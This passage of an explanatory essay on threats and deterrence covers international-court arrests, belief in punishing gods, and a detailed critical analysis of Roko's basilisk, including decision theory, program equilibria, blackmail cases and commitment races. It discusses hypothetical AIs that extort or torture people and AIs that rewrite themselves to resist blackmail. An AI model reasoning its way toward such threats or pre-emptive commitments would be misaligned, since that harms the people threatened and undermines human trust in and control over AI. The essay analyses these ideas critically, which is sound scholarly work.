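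Recent cases show how much the court depends on individual governments. In March 2025, Philippine police arrested the former president Rodrigo Duterte on a warrant from the court and sent him to The Hague. He had taken the Philippines out of the court in 2019, but he no longer controlled the police, and his family had fallen out with his successor. Other governments have not handed over suspects. Mongolia welcomed Vladimir Putin in September 2024 and Hungary welcomed Benjamin Netanyahu in April 2025, although both countries were members and the court had issued warrants for both men. In January 2025, Italy arrested a Libyan police commander whom the court wanted, then released him and flew him home.

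A leader can therefore expect to be fairly safe as long as he stays in power and is careful about where he travels. This gives him a reason to avoid atrocities, but also a reason never to leave office if he has already committed them.

### Leaders who cling to power

Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, found evidence of the second effect. Brutal rulers used to retire abroad in comfort, as Idi Amin of Uganda did in Saudi Arabia. Before 1998, leaders who had presided over mass atrocities went into exile about as often as other leaders. Since then, they have been about six times less likely to do so. In 1998, governments agreed to create the court, and British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London.

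The same threat can have both effects. Suppose a leader values keeping power at 100, a comfortable exile at 50, and prison or death at 0. He is losing a civil war and has a 40 percent chance of winning if he fights on. Fighting is worth 40 to him, so he goes into exile. But if he has committed atrocities and faces a one-in-four risk of arrest abroad, exile is worth only 37.5 and he keeps fighting.

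Before he has committed any atrocities, the same leader knows that if he orders a massacre and later finds himself losing, he will have to settle for 40 instead of 50. If he thinks there is an even chance of this, the massacre carries an expected loss of 5, and he will order it only if he expects to gain more than that from it.

This also answers Jo and Simmons, who find it odd that critics call the court too weak to deter crimes and yet strong enough to prolong wars. A leader who is already guilty would face arrest even if he behaved well from now on, so the threat can keep him in office without giving him much reason to stop killing. The threat lacks the promise that, as Schelling noted, most threats include. To make that promise, the court would have to offer him safety if he stepped down, but other leaders would then expect the same offer and have less reason to avoid atrocities.

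Krcmaric therefore concludes in *The Justice Dilemma* that international justice both deters atrocities and prolongs conflicts. The evidence on exile has limits, because other things also changed around 1998. The Cold War had ended a few years earlier, and the great powers had lost much of their interest in rescuing old allies. Some guilty leaders can also still find refuge. Krcmaric named Syria's Bashar al-Assad as a ruler who preferred clinging to power, but Assad fled to Russia when rebels reached Damascus in December 2024. Russia is not a member of the court and had little to fear from sheltering him.

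### Punishers people only believe in

Belief in a god who punishes wrongdoers removes several of these difficulties. Believers expect such a god to notice everything they do and to need no police or majority of helpers. If they expect punishment after death, they cannot expect to escape it by dying first, and they can keep believing in it without ever seeing anyone punished. The threat can work even if no one is ever punished, provided people believe in it.

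In *Moralistic Gods, Supernatural Punishment and the Expansion of Human Sociality* (2016), Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect how people treat strangers. They recruited 591 people from eight communities in places including Fiji, Siberia and Tanzania. In one game, participants divided coins between a cup for themselves and a cup for a stranger of the same religion who lived far away. In another, the cups were for a local member of their religion and a distant one.

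Before placing each coin, participants silently picked a cup and then rolled a die. The colour it showed determined whether they were supposed to put the coin in the cup they had picked or in the other one. Nobody else could know which cup they had picked, so each person could cheat without being caught. Honest players would put half their coins in each cup on average, so the researchers could detect cheating across many people but not identify who had cheated.

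People who described their god as more punishing, and as knowing more about what humans think and do, gave more coins to the distant strangers. This fits the idea that they expected a punisher to be watching when no human could. But the researchers did not assign people their beliefs, so upbringing might have made some people both fairer to strangers and more likely to see their god as punishing.

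The strangers also shared the participants' religion, so the results do not show that fear of a god makes people fairer to everyone. Participants had usually grown up among people with the same beliefs, so they may react quite differently to a punisher they have just heard of, whose existence is supported only by an argument.

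## Roko's basilisk: the argument and what it would take to work

Roko's basilisk is an argument about a punisher of this kind, a future artificial intelligence (AI) that would harm people who had not helped create it. Readers named it after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance because, if the argument were right, just hearing it would put a person in danger. Most people who discussed the argument when it appeared rejected it. The threat could work only if people today could predict in detail how a particular future AI would make decisions, and as far as anyone knows, nobody can.

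### The argument

Roko posted the argument on LessWrong in July 2010. He was writing for people who gave money to reduce existential risks, such as the risk of human extinction. The AI he had in mind would follow a proposal by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called coherent extrapolated volition. This was a hypothetical method by which an AI could pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Roko's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

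1. People may one day build an extremely powerful AI that pursues humanity's considered goals.
2. That AI would save many lives, so by its own standards it would be better if people built it sooner and were more certain to succeed.
3. Some people alive now could help, for example by donating more to work on existential risks.
4. If they expected the AI to punish anyone who understood the risks but gave too little, some of them would give more.
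5. The AI might follow a decision theory that favours carrying out this punishment, even though the donations would by then lie in the past.
6. The AI might therefore punish people who knew about the risks and did not give all their disposable income. The likeliest targets would be people who had thought about this possibility, because they would be best able to predict what the AI would do.

Roko called such punishment unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". He concluded that people should not build an AI that reasoned this way. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a later LessWrong post, quotes his exchange with a reader who objected that threats of torture would bring the institute developing the AI a mob with pitchforks rather than donations. Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted the designers to replace coherent extrapolated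 volition with something that could not threaten the people trying to help.

Many retellings leave this out. In The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, for example, people have to choose between helping an all-powerful AI that will make them obsolete and risking eternal punishment.

Yudkowsky responded to the post by calling Roko an idiot, deleting the discussion and banning the topic for about five years. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the critical website RationalWiki, his deletion notice said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had mentioned one person who had nightmares about the idea, and he later wrote that he wished he had never come across it. In 2014, Yudkowsky explained that he had never thought Roko was right but had feared that some variant might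 work, and saw no benefit in spreading it. The ban drew attention to the argument, which by 2014 had appeared in the webcomic *xkcd* and the magazine *Slate*. *Slate* reported that at least some LessWrong members believed the premises, but LessWrong's own article says that the ban is the only evidence anyone has offered of widespread belief. One user, Gwern, thought that only a few members took the argument very seriously. There is good evidence that the idea distressed a few people, but not that a community believed it or that anyone used it to raise money.

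### Newcomb's problem

Step 5 is the hardest to understand, because punishing people cannot change what they have already done. Roko relied on ideas about how to choose when somebody else has predicted the choice.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a woman who faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1 million or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the $1 million in box B if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

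Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best causal effects. Nothing the woman does now can change what is in box B, and taking both boxes gets her an extra $1,000 either way, so according to CDT she should take both. But the predictor has probably foreseen this. People who take both boxes get $11,000 on average, while people who take only box B get $990,000.

Under logical decision theories, the woman should take only box B. These theories include Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory. On this view, people should choose as if they were determining the output of their decision procedure wherever somebody runs or predicts it. If the woman's reasoning leads her to take only box B, an accurate model of her reasoning will produce the same answer, and the predictor will have filled the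 box.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they will give the same answer to the same sum.

The same difference appears in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Each player gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of CDT reasons that defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000. A follower of a logical decision theory reasons that both copies will make the same choice and that they do better if both cooperate, so each gets $1 million.

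These theories do not treat every correlation this way. Suppose smoking were harmless, but a hidden lesion caused both cancer and a love of smoking. Smokers would then get cancer more often, but someone who enjoyed smoking would gain nothing by quitting. The lesion does not contain a model of the person's decision, so a different decision would not have meant a different lesion. The predictor, by contrast, filled the box according to what she expected the woman to decide. A threat from the future can work this way only if the target's expectation depends on how the punisher actually decides.

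Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, much as Lewis and Parfit said of threats that are useful to make but pointless to carry out. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards people for what they will choose, not for how they reach the decision. They also point out that a follower of CDT would bind herself in advance to take one box. Philosophers still disagree about who is right, but Roko's argument needs only a future AI that follows a logical decision theory, whether or not that theory is correct.

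### Alice and Bob

LessWrong's article explains the resulting threat with two characters. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that will run later. Alice is certain that Bob will exist and knows his source code exactly. Bob wants her to leave him a large sum of money. If she leaves him nothing, his code may or may not make him do something she would hate.

Suppose the money is worth 100 to Bob and punishing Alice would reduce his payoff by 5. Alice would rather pay than be punished. The table shows Bob's payoff.

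| Bob's policy | Alice pays | Alice refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Punish if she refuses | 100 | −5 |
| Never punish | 100 | 0 |

If Bob follows CDT, he will not punish Alice. By the time he runs, she has already paid or refused, so punishing her would cost him 5 and gain him nothing. Alice can see this in his code and keeps her money.

If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he may take into account that Alice has in effect been running a copy of his code in her head. If his policy is to punish refusal, she would have foreseen the punishment and paid, which is worth 100 to him. If his policy is never to punish, she would have foreseen that and refused, which is worth nothing to him. He therefore does better with a policy of punishing, and he never has to carry out the punishment as long as Alice predicts him correctly and gives in.

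This is an acausal threat, one that nobody communicates and that works only because the target predicts what the punisher would do. It has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with Alice as the predictor. She acts first, based on what she expects Bob to choose later. Bob is like the woman facing the boxes, and carrying out a punishment that leaves him worse off is like leaving the $1,000 behind.

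This threat would not work unless humans could predict the AI, even if the AI could predict every human perfectly. People often imagine the AI as the predictor because it would be much more intelligent than they are.

The example also assumes that Alice gives in. If she would refuse regardless of Bob's code, his policy of punishing would lose him 5 and gain him nothing. LessWrong's article notes that nobody has formally shown that a follower of a logical decision theory would give in to such a threat, even though these theories might allow somebody to make one.

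### Why being believed is better than following through

Real people cannot read a future AI's code. Suppose, then, that Alice pays with probability x if Bob really would punish her and with probability y if he would not. By adopting a policy of punishing, Bob gains 100 × (x − y) on average, because that is how much more often she pays. But he then has to punish her whenever she refuses, which costs him 5 × (1 − x) on average. The policy is worthwhile for him only if

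100 × (x − y) > 5 × (1 − x).

| What Alice is like | Pays if Bob would punish (x) | Pays if he would not (y) | Bob's average gain from really being a punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads his code perfectly | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Can partly read his code | 60% | 40% | 18 |
| Frightened by the argument, but cannot read his code | 90% | 90% | −0.5 |
| Unmoved by the argument | 1% | 1% | −4.95 |

In the third row, Bob benefits greatly from Alice's fear, since she pays 90 percent of the time. But she would be just as afraid if he didn't intend to punish her, so he gains nothing by intending to. Her fear alone therefore gives him no reason to follow through, but he would have one if she could tell a real punisher from one who only seems to be one.

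Yudkowsky objected on Reddit in 2014 that an AI trying to blackmail people would much prefer to have them believe in the punishment without spending resources on carrying it out. People could rule out such a bluff only if they knew the AI very well. He thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to become a target this way even if they tried.

A worried reader might reply that the knowledge need not be very good. In Newcomb's problem, even if the predictor is right only 51 percent of the time, people who take one box get $510,000 on average, while people who take both get $491,000. Similarly, if punishing lowered Bob's payoff by 0.01 instead of 5, he would have a reason to punish even if doing so made Alice only a hundredth of a percentage point more likely to pay. A very powerful AI might lose that little by punishing.

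But x and y must still differ because of what this particular AI would do. Someone who concludes from a blog post that a rational AI would punish them would reach the same conclusion if the AI turned out to be harmless. People might be slightly more likely to expect punishment if logical decision theories really did recommend it, since general reasoning about rational agents may track the truth a little. Nobody has proved that this effect is zero. But the AI could study what people had actually written and thought, and if they had no way to tell its real policy from a bluff, it would have no reason to accept even a small loss to adopt a real policy of punishment.

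The AI would also lack the usual reasons for punishing after the event. A chain store fights one rival to deter the next, but an AI that was already secure would not need anyone else to help create it.

### Would a benevolent AI do it?

Roko's AI was supposed to share humanity's goals, which makes step 6 harder to defend. An AI that cared about people would count the target's suffering as a loss, even if the punishment were easy to carry out.

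According to *Roko's basilisk*, the utilitarian case for punishment was that more than 150,000 people die every day, and an AI that arrived sooner could save some of them. If the threat worked perfectly, it might save many lives without harming anyone. But Roko imagined that the AI might punish the less generous half of the people working to reduce existential risk. The threat would have failed to persuade these people, and hurting them would not bring back anyone who had died.

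Yudkowsky said it was obvious to him that an AI built on coherent extrapolated volition would never behave this way, because torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values. He added that if he had expected a design to lead to torture, he would have built a different AI.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later post, accepts that Roko's original AI is unlikely to exist and substitutes one whose goals depend simply on its own existence. This avoids the conflict with human values, since such an AI need not care about anyone. But it removes the reason people had for building the AI, and it does not help anyone today predict whether the AI would follow through on its threat.

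The targets may also be dead before the AI exists, so some versions of the argument have the AI punish a simulation of them instead. *Roko's basilisk* objects that an accurate simulation would need an enormous amount of information about the person, much of which would no longer exist. The targets would also have to care about the simulation's future as they do about their own. Someone who regarded the simulation as a different person might pity it, but would have less reason to feel threatened.

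### What it takes for two agents to verify each other

Computer scientists have studied what Alice and Bob would need to know about each other. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a Nash equilibrium of such a game a program equilibrium.

In the earlier dollar version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets $15. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other player's program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, both get $10. A player who switches to any other program makes the opposing CliqueBot defect and gets at most $1. The players can therefore cooperate in a game they play only once.

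This equilibrium is fragile. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues point out that two versions of CliqueBot would defect against each other if their code differed slightly. They studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

When two FairBots meet, each is looking for a proof about the other, which seems to lead in a circle. A result in logic called Löb's theorem breaks the circle. It says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate:

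1. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
2. The formal system can establish step 1 by examining the two programs.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate.
4. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could earn $15 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself but defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally.

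Yudkowsky drew a similar comparison with the basilisk, in which the AI defects by letting people believe in the punishment and then not carrying it out. Someone who obeys the AI without being able to check what it would do is like the program that always cooperates, and an AI has no reason to keep its side of a bargain with such a person.

Proofs of this kind may be impossible to find for a large neural network, whose behaviour is hard to deduce from its code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, therefore study programs that run each other. Oesterheld proposed one such program in 2019. It cooperates outright with some small probability, such as 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program and cooperates only if the simulated program does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation can start another, but after about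 20 runs on average, one run cooperates outright. Each earlier run then cooperates in turn, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defected against one of them would get $15 one time in twenty and $1 the rest of the time, an average of $1.70 instead of $10.

With three players, each program has two others to simulate. At 5 percent, each run would start an average of 1.9 more, so there would be more than 600 runs ten levels down. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which lets them coordinate how deep the simulations go. They also prove that simulation-based programs without this shared randomness cannot reach every outcome possible in a program equilibrium. The basilisk has many targets, and each would have to consider the others as well as the AI.

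Players who can verify each other can still treat each other badly. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games much like the one for repeated games. It allows the same exploitation in the dollar game, with average payoffs of $2 and $14. So Roko was right that the knowledge that lets agents cooperate might also support extortion.

But Alice and Bob's situation is very different from ours. In a program game, both programs already exist, and each can read or run the other. Nobody has written the basilisk's code, and even if somebody had, people could not run a superintelligent AI in their heads. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial, and say that people's ability to read each other psychologically only very slightly resembles what their programs do.

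Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study cases between these extremes. In their model, each program receives only a belief about which program it faces. If the belief identifies the other program exactly, the result is an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the other program is, the result is the original game, where players can only choose a move. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium.

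People thinking about an AI that nobody has designed are close to the second extreme. Their beliefs about it come from arguments and stories, and would be the same for many different AIs. In the game without transparency, Bob acts last and has no reason to punish.

### People would have to build it first

Even a punisher that everyone could predict would need someone to create it. The basilisk is in the same position as the movement that told ten people to help or be punished when it won.

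As in that game, let r be the chance that people will build the AI without one's own help, and q the chance that it would then punish those who refused. With a punishment five times as bad as helping, fear is a reason to help only if 5qr is above 1. The objections to following through suggest that q is very small. If it were one in a thousand, the punishment would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad as helping to influence even someone who was sure that the AI would exist. (An infinitely bad punishment would pass any such test, a problem the basilisk shares with Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the stakes are infinite.)

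If people would help only out of fear, r again depends on what they expect of each other. If nobody expects the others to help, the AI never exists and so can't punish anyone. The reception of Roko's post gave people little reason to expect others to give in.

The ten people in the game could only help the movement or refuse, but the people who build an AI can also choose to build one that doesn't punish anyone. To create the basilisk, they would have to agree to build a powerful AI that would threaten them.

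### If somebody builds it anyway

The obvious reply is that powerful AI can be built without frightened helpers. Companies and governments may build it for profit, security or scientific interest, and one of their systems might punish people even though nobody intended it to. One person's refusal to help would not stop such an AI from being built, just as the four remaining people could not stop a movement that already had six sincere supporters.

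This is a good reply to the coordination objection, because if powerful AI is coming regardless, people can't count on everyone else's refusal to protect them. But r has to be the chance that people build the particular kind of AI that might punish them. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that powerful AI will exist, but thinks that only one such AI in a thousand would care who helped create it. The chance of facing an AI that cares is then less than one in a thousand, and that AI would still need a reason to carry out the punishment.

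The reply also implies that the AI would gain less from a threat. If people would build it even if everyone ignored the argument, its existence doesn't depend on the threat, though the threat might make it arrive a little sooner. Arriving sooner could matter a great deal to a benevolent AI that wanted to save lives, but that AI has the strongest reason not to torture anyone. An AI that cared only about existing would gain much less from it. But if the AI's existence did depend on people who had heard the argument, they could prevent it by all ignoring the threat.

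Even if somebody is certain to build a powerful AI, people cannot infer from that how it will decide. In the earlier calculation, x and y stay equal for someone who cannot distinguish an AI that would follow through from one that would not. People might learn more as the AI neared completion, because its developers could inspect and test it. But if the developers found that it planned to punish people who had not helped, they could still change the design or stop building it.

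## Whether the target should give in

A target who gives in whenever the punishment would be worse gives other people a reason to make threats. Some people therefore adopt a refusal policy, a settled disposition not to give in, so that threatening them is not worthwhile. This works well against some punishers and badly against others.

### What a refusal policy saves

Suppose a punisher can demand 3 from people and do a harm of 10 to anyone who does not pay. Someone who has already received the threat loses less by paying. But if the punisher can predict who will pay, he will threaten those people every time, and each of them will lose 3. He gains nothing by threatening people who would refuse, so he threatens them only with some smaller probability e, perhaps because he has misjudged them. If he always follows through, refusers lose 10e on average, and refusing is the better policy if

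10e < 3, or e < 0.3.

If he misjudges one refuser in twenty, refusers lose 0.5 on average, a sixth of what payers lose.

The choice also depends on how often payers receive threats. If only one payer in five receives one, payers lose 0.6 on average, and refusing is better only if e is below 6 percent.

A policy of refusing to give in does little against a punisher who does not adjust to it. A driver who resolves never to pay a parking fine will get as many tickets as anyone else, because the authorities have other drivers to deter. An enemy who enjoys hurting people will not be deterred either. The policy works best when the punisher gains from the threat only if the target gives in, and can tell in advance that this target won't.

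### Blackmail by someone who can predict the answer

Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a case, which they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She wants the money but not the risk, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and her predictions are perfect.

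A target who follows causal decision theory will pay, because the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. So will a follower of evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. Both targets would have paid beforehand for a way to commit themselves to refusing.

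A follower of functional decision theory refuses to give in, even if she has not committed to refusing in advance. She reasons that if her way of deciding led to refusal, the blackmailer would have predicted it and left her alone. The blackmailer does predict it and never sends the letter.

The advice depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09 percent of the time. Refusers then lose $900 on average, while payers always lose $1,000, so Yudkowsky and Soares say that the target should refuse even with the letter in her hand. Above 0.1 percent, refusers would lose more than $1,000 on average, and she should pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 percent as a case for paying, but by their own payoffs she should still refuse at that rate. They probably meant 0.11 percent.)

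### When the blackmailer already has the code

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that followers of causal decision theory who would like to bind themselves sometimes need more than an early enough opportunity. They imagine an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher known for honesty and accurate predictions can release a virus that will cost the AI and himself at least $150 million each, unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay.

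If the researcher is about to steal its code, an AI that follows causal decision theory will want to rewrite itself first so that it refuses to give in. The researcher will then read the new code and give up.

In retro blackmail, the researcher already has the AI's original code. The AI can still rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus, and he tries to predict from the old code whether it will. The AI would do best to make itself refuse to pay, since he would foresee this and leave it alone. But under causal decision theory, nothing the AI does now can affect what the researcher learns from his copy. If the copy shows that the AI will pay, he will release the virus anyway, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The AI therefore leaves itself able to pay. If it were certain of this prediction, it would even give up $49 million to stop someone from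 making it refuse.

Choosing a whole policy in advance, instead of one act at a time, solves only the first problem.

| How the AI decides | Researcher reads its current code | Researcher has only its original code |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory, one act at a time | Pays | Pays |
| Causal decision theory, choosing a policy | Refuses | Pays |
| Logical decision theory | Refuses | Refuses |

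The logical decision theories recommend refusing in both cases because they treat the AI's choice and the researcher's prediction as results of the same reasoning. Levinstein and Soares (2020) call this link subjunctive dependence in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. But Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of what would follow if a program gave a different answer from the one it actually gives. The advice is clear when the researcher runs an exact copy of the AI, but much less clear when he has only a rough idea of how it thinks.

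Evidential decision theory has a different weakness. Its followers may pay even when nobody is threatening them. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, the AI thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is coming asks the AI for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and he predicts it will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts it won't. He explains this in his message. Once the AI receives the message, paying would be proof that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends paying, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An AI that would pay loses about $100 million on average, while one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

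### Refusing after the threat has arrived

Many philosophers find it absurd to refuse to give in once a threat has been made. The decision theorist Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the target is certain never to face a similar situation again. Schwarz says it would be "insane" not to pay. The blackmailer would probably have left a refuser alone, but this target has already been blackmailed, and neither paying nor refusing can change that now.

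Suppose the blackmailer with the $1,000 demand mistakes one refuser in 10,000 for a payer. Out of 10,000 refusers, one gets the letter and loses $1,000,000. If all 10,000 were payers, they would all get the letter and lose $10 million in total. Schwarz asks what the one unlucky refuser should do, and that person would be better off paying. Yudkowsky and Soares ask instead which group it is better to belong to. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts. The dispute closely resembles the one between Lewis and Gauthier over whether to carry out a threat that has failed.

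The philosopher William MacAskill made the objection more general in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He proposed that someone who is certain what each option will lead to should choose the one with the best outcome, and described a case where functional decision theory breaks this rule. A person must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them to death if they take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected the person to take the right box, and she has left a note explaining this. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, because people disposed to take it almost never find a bomb in it and so save $100.

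Abram Demski, a researcher who works on such theories, replied that one should judge a choice by the probabilities before the person saw the bomb. By that standard, people who would take the left box do better on average unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100. This explains why the advice is consistent, but someone looking at the bomb may reasonably ask why the earlier probabilities should still matter.

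MacAskill suggested judging acts and people separately. On his view, paying a blackmailer can be the right act even though it is better to be someone who refuses. This is close to what Lewis and Parfit said about threats. Under both his view and functional decision theory, people who still have time should become the kind who refuse, so the two views differ mainly over people who receive a threat they have not prepared for.

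Schwarz points out that people can also refuse for more ordinary reasons, such as pride. In the first example, the target would lose 3 by paying and 10 by refusing. If giving in would also humiliate a proud target, and the humiliation were as bad as losing 8, paying would mean a total loss of 11, and even causal decision theory would recommend refusing. Blackmailers have reason to avoid people they know to be proud or vengeful. Schwarz thinks evolution may have produced people who resist blackmail by giving them these traits, without giving them a new theory of rational choice.

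### Who commits first

So far the punisher has predicted what the target will do and adapted to it. He could instead commit to threatening everyone and punishing every refusal, whatever he expects them to do. A target who learns of this commitment does better by paying 3 than by losing 10.

Daniel Kokotajlo described the resulting danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). If whoever commits first gets their way, both sides will want to commit as soon as possible, perhaps before they understand the situation. This worried him partly because advanced AIs might be able to modify themselves. The problem arises among agents Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, who do not care how their present options came about, even if somebody's malice produced them. They will give in to anyone who has already committed. If the target has also committed to refusing, the punisher has to inflict the harm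 and gets nothing for it.

Yudkowsky thinks that sensible agents would not get into such races. LessWrong's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes his answer, which uses the ultimatum game. In this game, two people can divide $10 if they agree on the split, and otherwise get nothing. Yudkowsky considers $5 each fair. If the other person demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other person gets slightly less than $5 on average. The table extends his rule to larger demands.

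| Other person's demand | Chance of agreeing (just below) | Other person's average | His own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

Committing earlier does not help the other person, because Yudkowsky's response depends only on how much they demand. He can still accept some unfair offers, so he loses less than he would by refusing them all.

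The rule deters only people who expect it. Someone who has blindly committed to demanding $9 will still demand it, and both sides will on average do worse than if they had shared equally. The two sides may also disagree about what is fair. If one sincerely believes they deserve $6, the two will lose the whole $10 about one time in six, even though neither is trying to bully the other. Some LessWrong users doubt that commitment races have a good general solution, even in theory. One proposed remedy is a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, so that people can see each other's commitments and withdraw their own, but it protects only people who agree to wait.

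### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

Most people would say that the fair payment to a robber is nothing, so under Yudkowsky's rule the target should never pay. But a customer who always refused to pay a shopkeeper for bread would go hungry. Telling the two cases apart requires a baseline, meaning an account of what would have happened to the target without the robber or the shopkeeper. A robber's victim who refuses is worse off than if the robber had stayed at home, while a customer who refuses the shopkeeper's price is no worse off than if the shop did not exist.

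Choosing the baseline is often harder. Suppose a company has supplied a village with free water for years and now says it will stop unless each household pays. This looks like a threat compared with last year, but like an ordinary offer compared with a world without the company. If the company once promised free water in return for land, the villagers can argue that the baseline should be the company keeping its promise.

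People can also manipulate a baseline that depends on the recent past. A gang that has broken a shop's windows every week for a year can describe its demand for money as an offer to stop.

A better test for someone with a refusal policy is what the other side would do if it were certain the target would never give in. The water company might cut off the supply anyway to save money, so refusing would not protect the villagers. The gang would have no reason to keep breaking windows, so refusing might stop the damage. But many strikes would also count as threats by this test, because workers would not give up their wages if they were certain the employer would never give in. An employer who followed this test and refused every demand backed by a strike could lose far more than the workers were asking for.

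In a discussion of commitment races, not the basilisk, Yudkowsky treats a person who demands $6 instead of $5 differently from one who deliberately does whatever the target most dislikes in order to get concessions. LessWrong's article calls the second kind "utility function inverters" and includes the basilisk among them because it threatens torture. Yudkowsky would oppose such agents without making the same kind of threat against them, since he does not want a world full of these threats. But fines and prison also work because people dislike them. His distinction is clear enough for torture, but most people would still need some idea of legitimate punishment to decide which other threats to resist.

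### Punishers with opposite demands

Unlike a blackmail victim, someone worried about an unknown future AI doesn't know who is making the demand or what they want. One AI might punish people who failed to help create it, but another might punish people who had helped its rival. Humans might also punish people for helping. In the dialogue about the prisoners with the dials, Rowan wanted to punish people who had made a good outcome much less likely, which could include anyone who had helped to build a cruel AI.

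Let p₁ be the chance that a future punisher will harm a person for not helping, and p₂ the chance that one will harm them for helping. If the harm is H in both cases and helping costs C, fear is a reason to help only if

(p₁ − p₂) × H > C.

If the two chances are equal, the threats cancel out, and the target only loses C by helping. But when the harm is very large, even a tiny difference between the chances can outweigh C. Suppose that C is 1 and H is a million. If p₁ is three in a million and p₂ is one in a million, helping reduces the expected harm by 2, which is more than C. If the chances are the other way round, helping increases the expected harm by 2, in addition to the loss of C. Rival threats therefore make it unclear what a frightened target should do, but they don't necessarily cancel exactly.

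A person who has no idea which chance is larger can reasonably treat the difference as zero on average. To have a reason to help, they would need evidence that punishment for refusing is more likely, not just that it is possible.

One LessWrong reader suggested that rival AIs would also compete for helpers. An AI that rewarded its helpers as well as punishing everyone else would be more attractive than the basilisk. A second AI could offer the same reward for one cent, and a third could offer it without threatening anyone. People who prefer a world with less suffering would support the third. Another reader objected that the AIs would not have to keep these promises, so the most successful might be the best liar. People have only imagined these AIs and their offers so far, so this competition gives nobody a reason to trust one offer over another.

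### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The same problem arises in a much older argument. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because believers gain infinite happiness if God exists and lose little if God does not. A standard objection is that some other god might reward unbelievers or punish people who worship the wrong one.

This objection is weaker if one god is likelier than the others, because a believer could say that people should choose the likeliest one. If the stakes are infinite, though, that choice requires a rule beyond expected value, because a one-in-a-million chance of infinite happiness has the same infinite expected value as an even chance.

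Pascal's mugging replaces the infinite reward in Pascal's wager with an enormous finite harm. A stranger with no weapon asks for $5 and says he will otherwise use magical powers to torture a vast number of people. The target thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that this is true. If the stranger says he will torture 100 trillion people, the expected number of victims is 100, and a person who multiplies harms by their probabilities should pay. If the target is more sceptical, the stranger can name a larger number.

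One reply is that the probability should fall as the claim gets bigger, since anyone can name a larger number and doing so gives no evidence that the stranger can carry out the threat. If the probability falls at least in proportion to the number of victims, adding more victims doesn't make the threat stronger. A policy of refusing also makes sense because someone who gives $5 to one such stranger can expect to meet others, though this reason doesn't apply if nobody else will ever find out about the payment.

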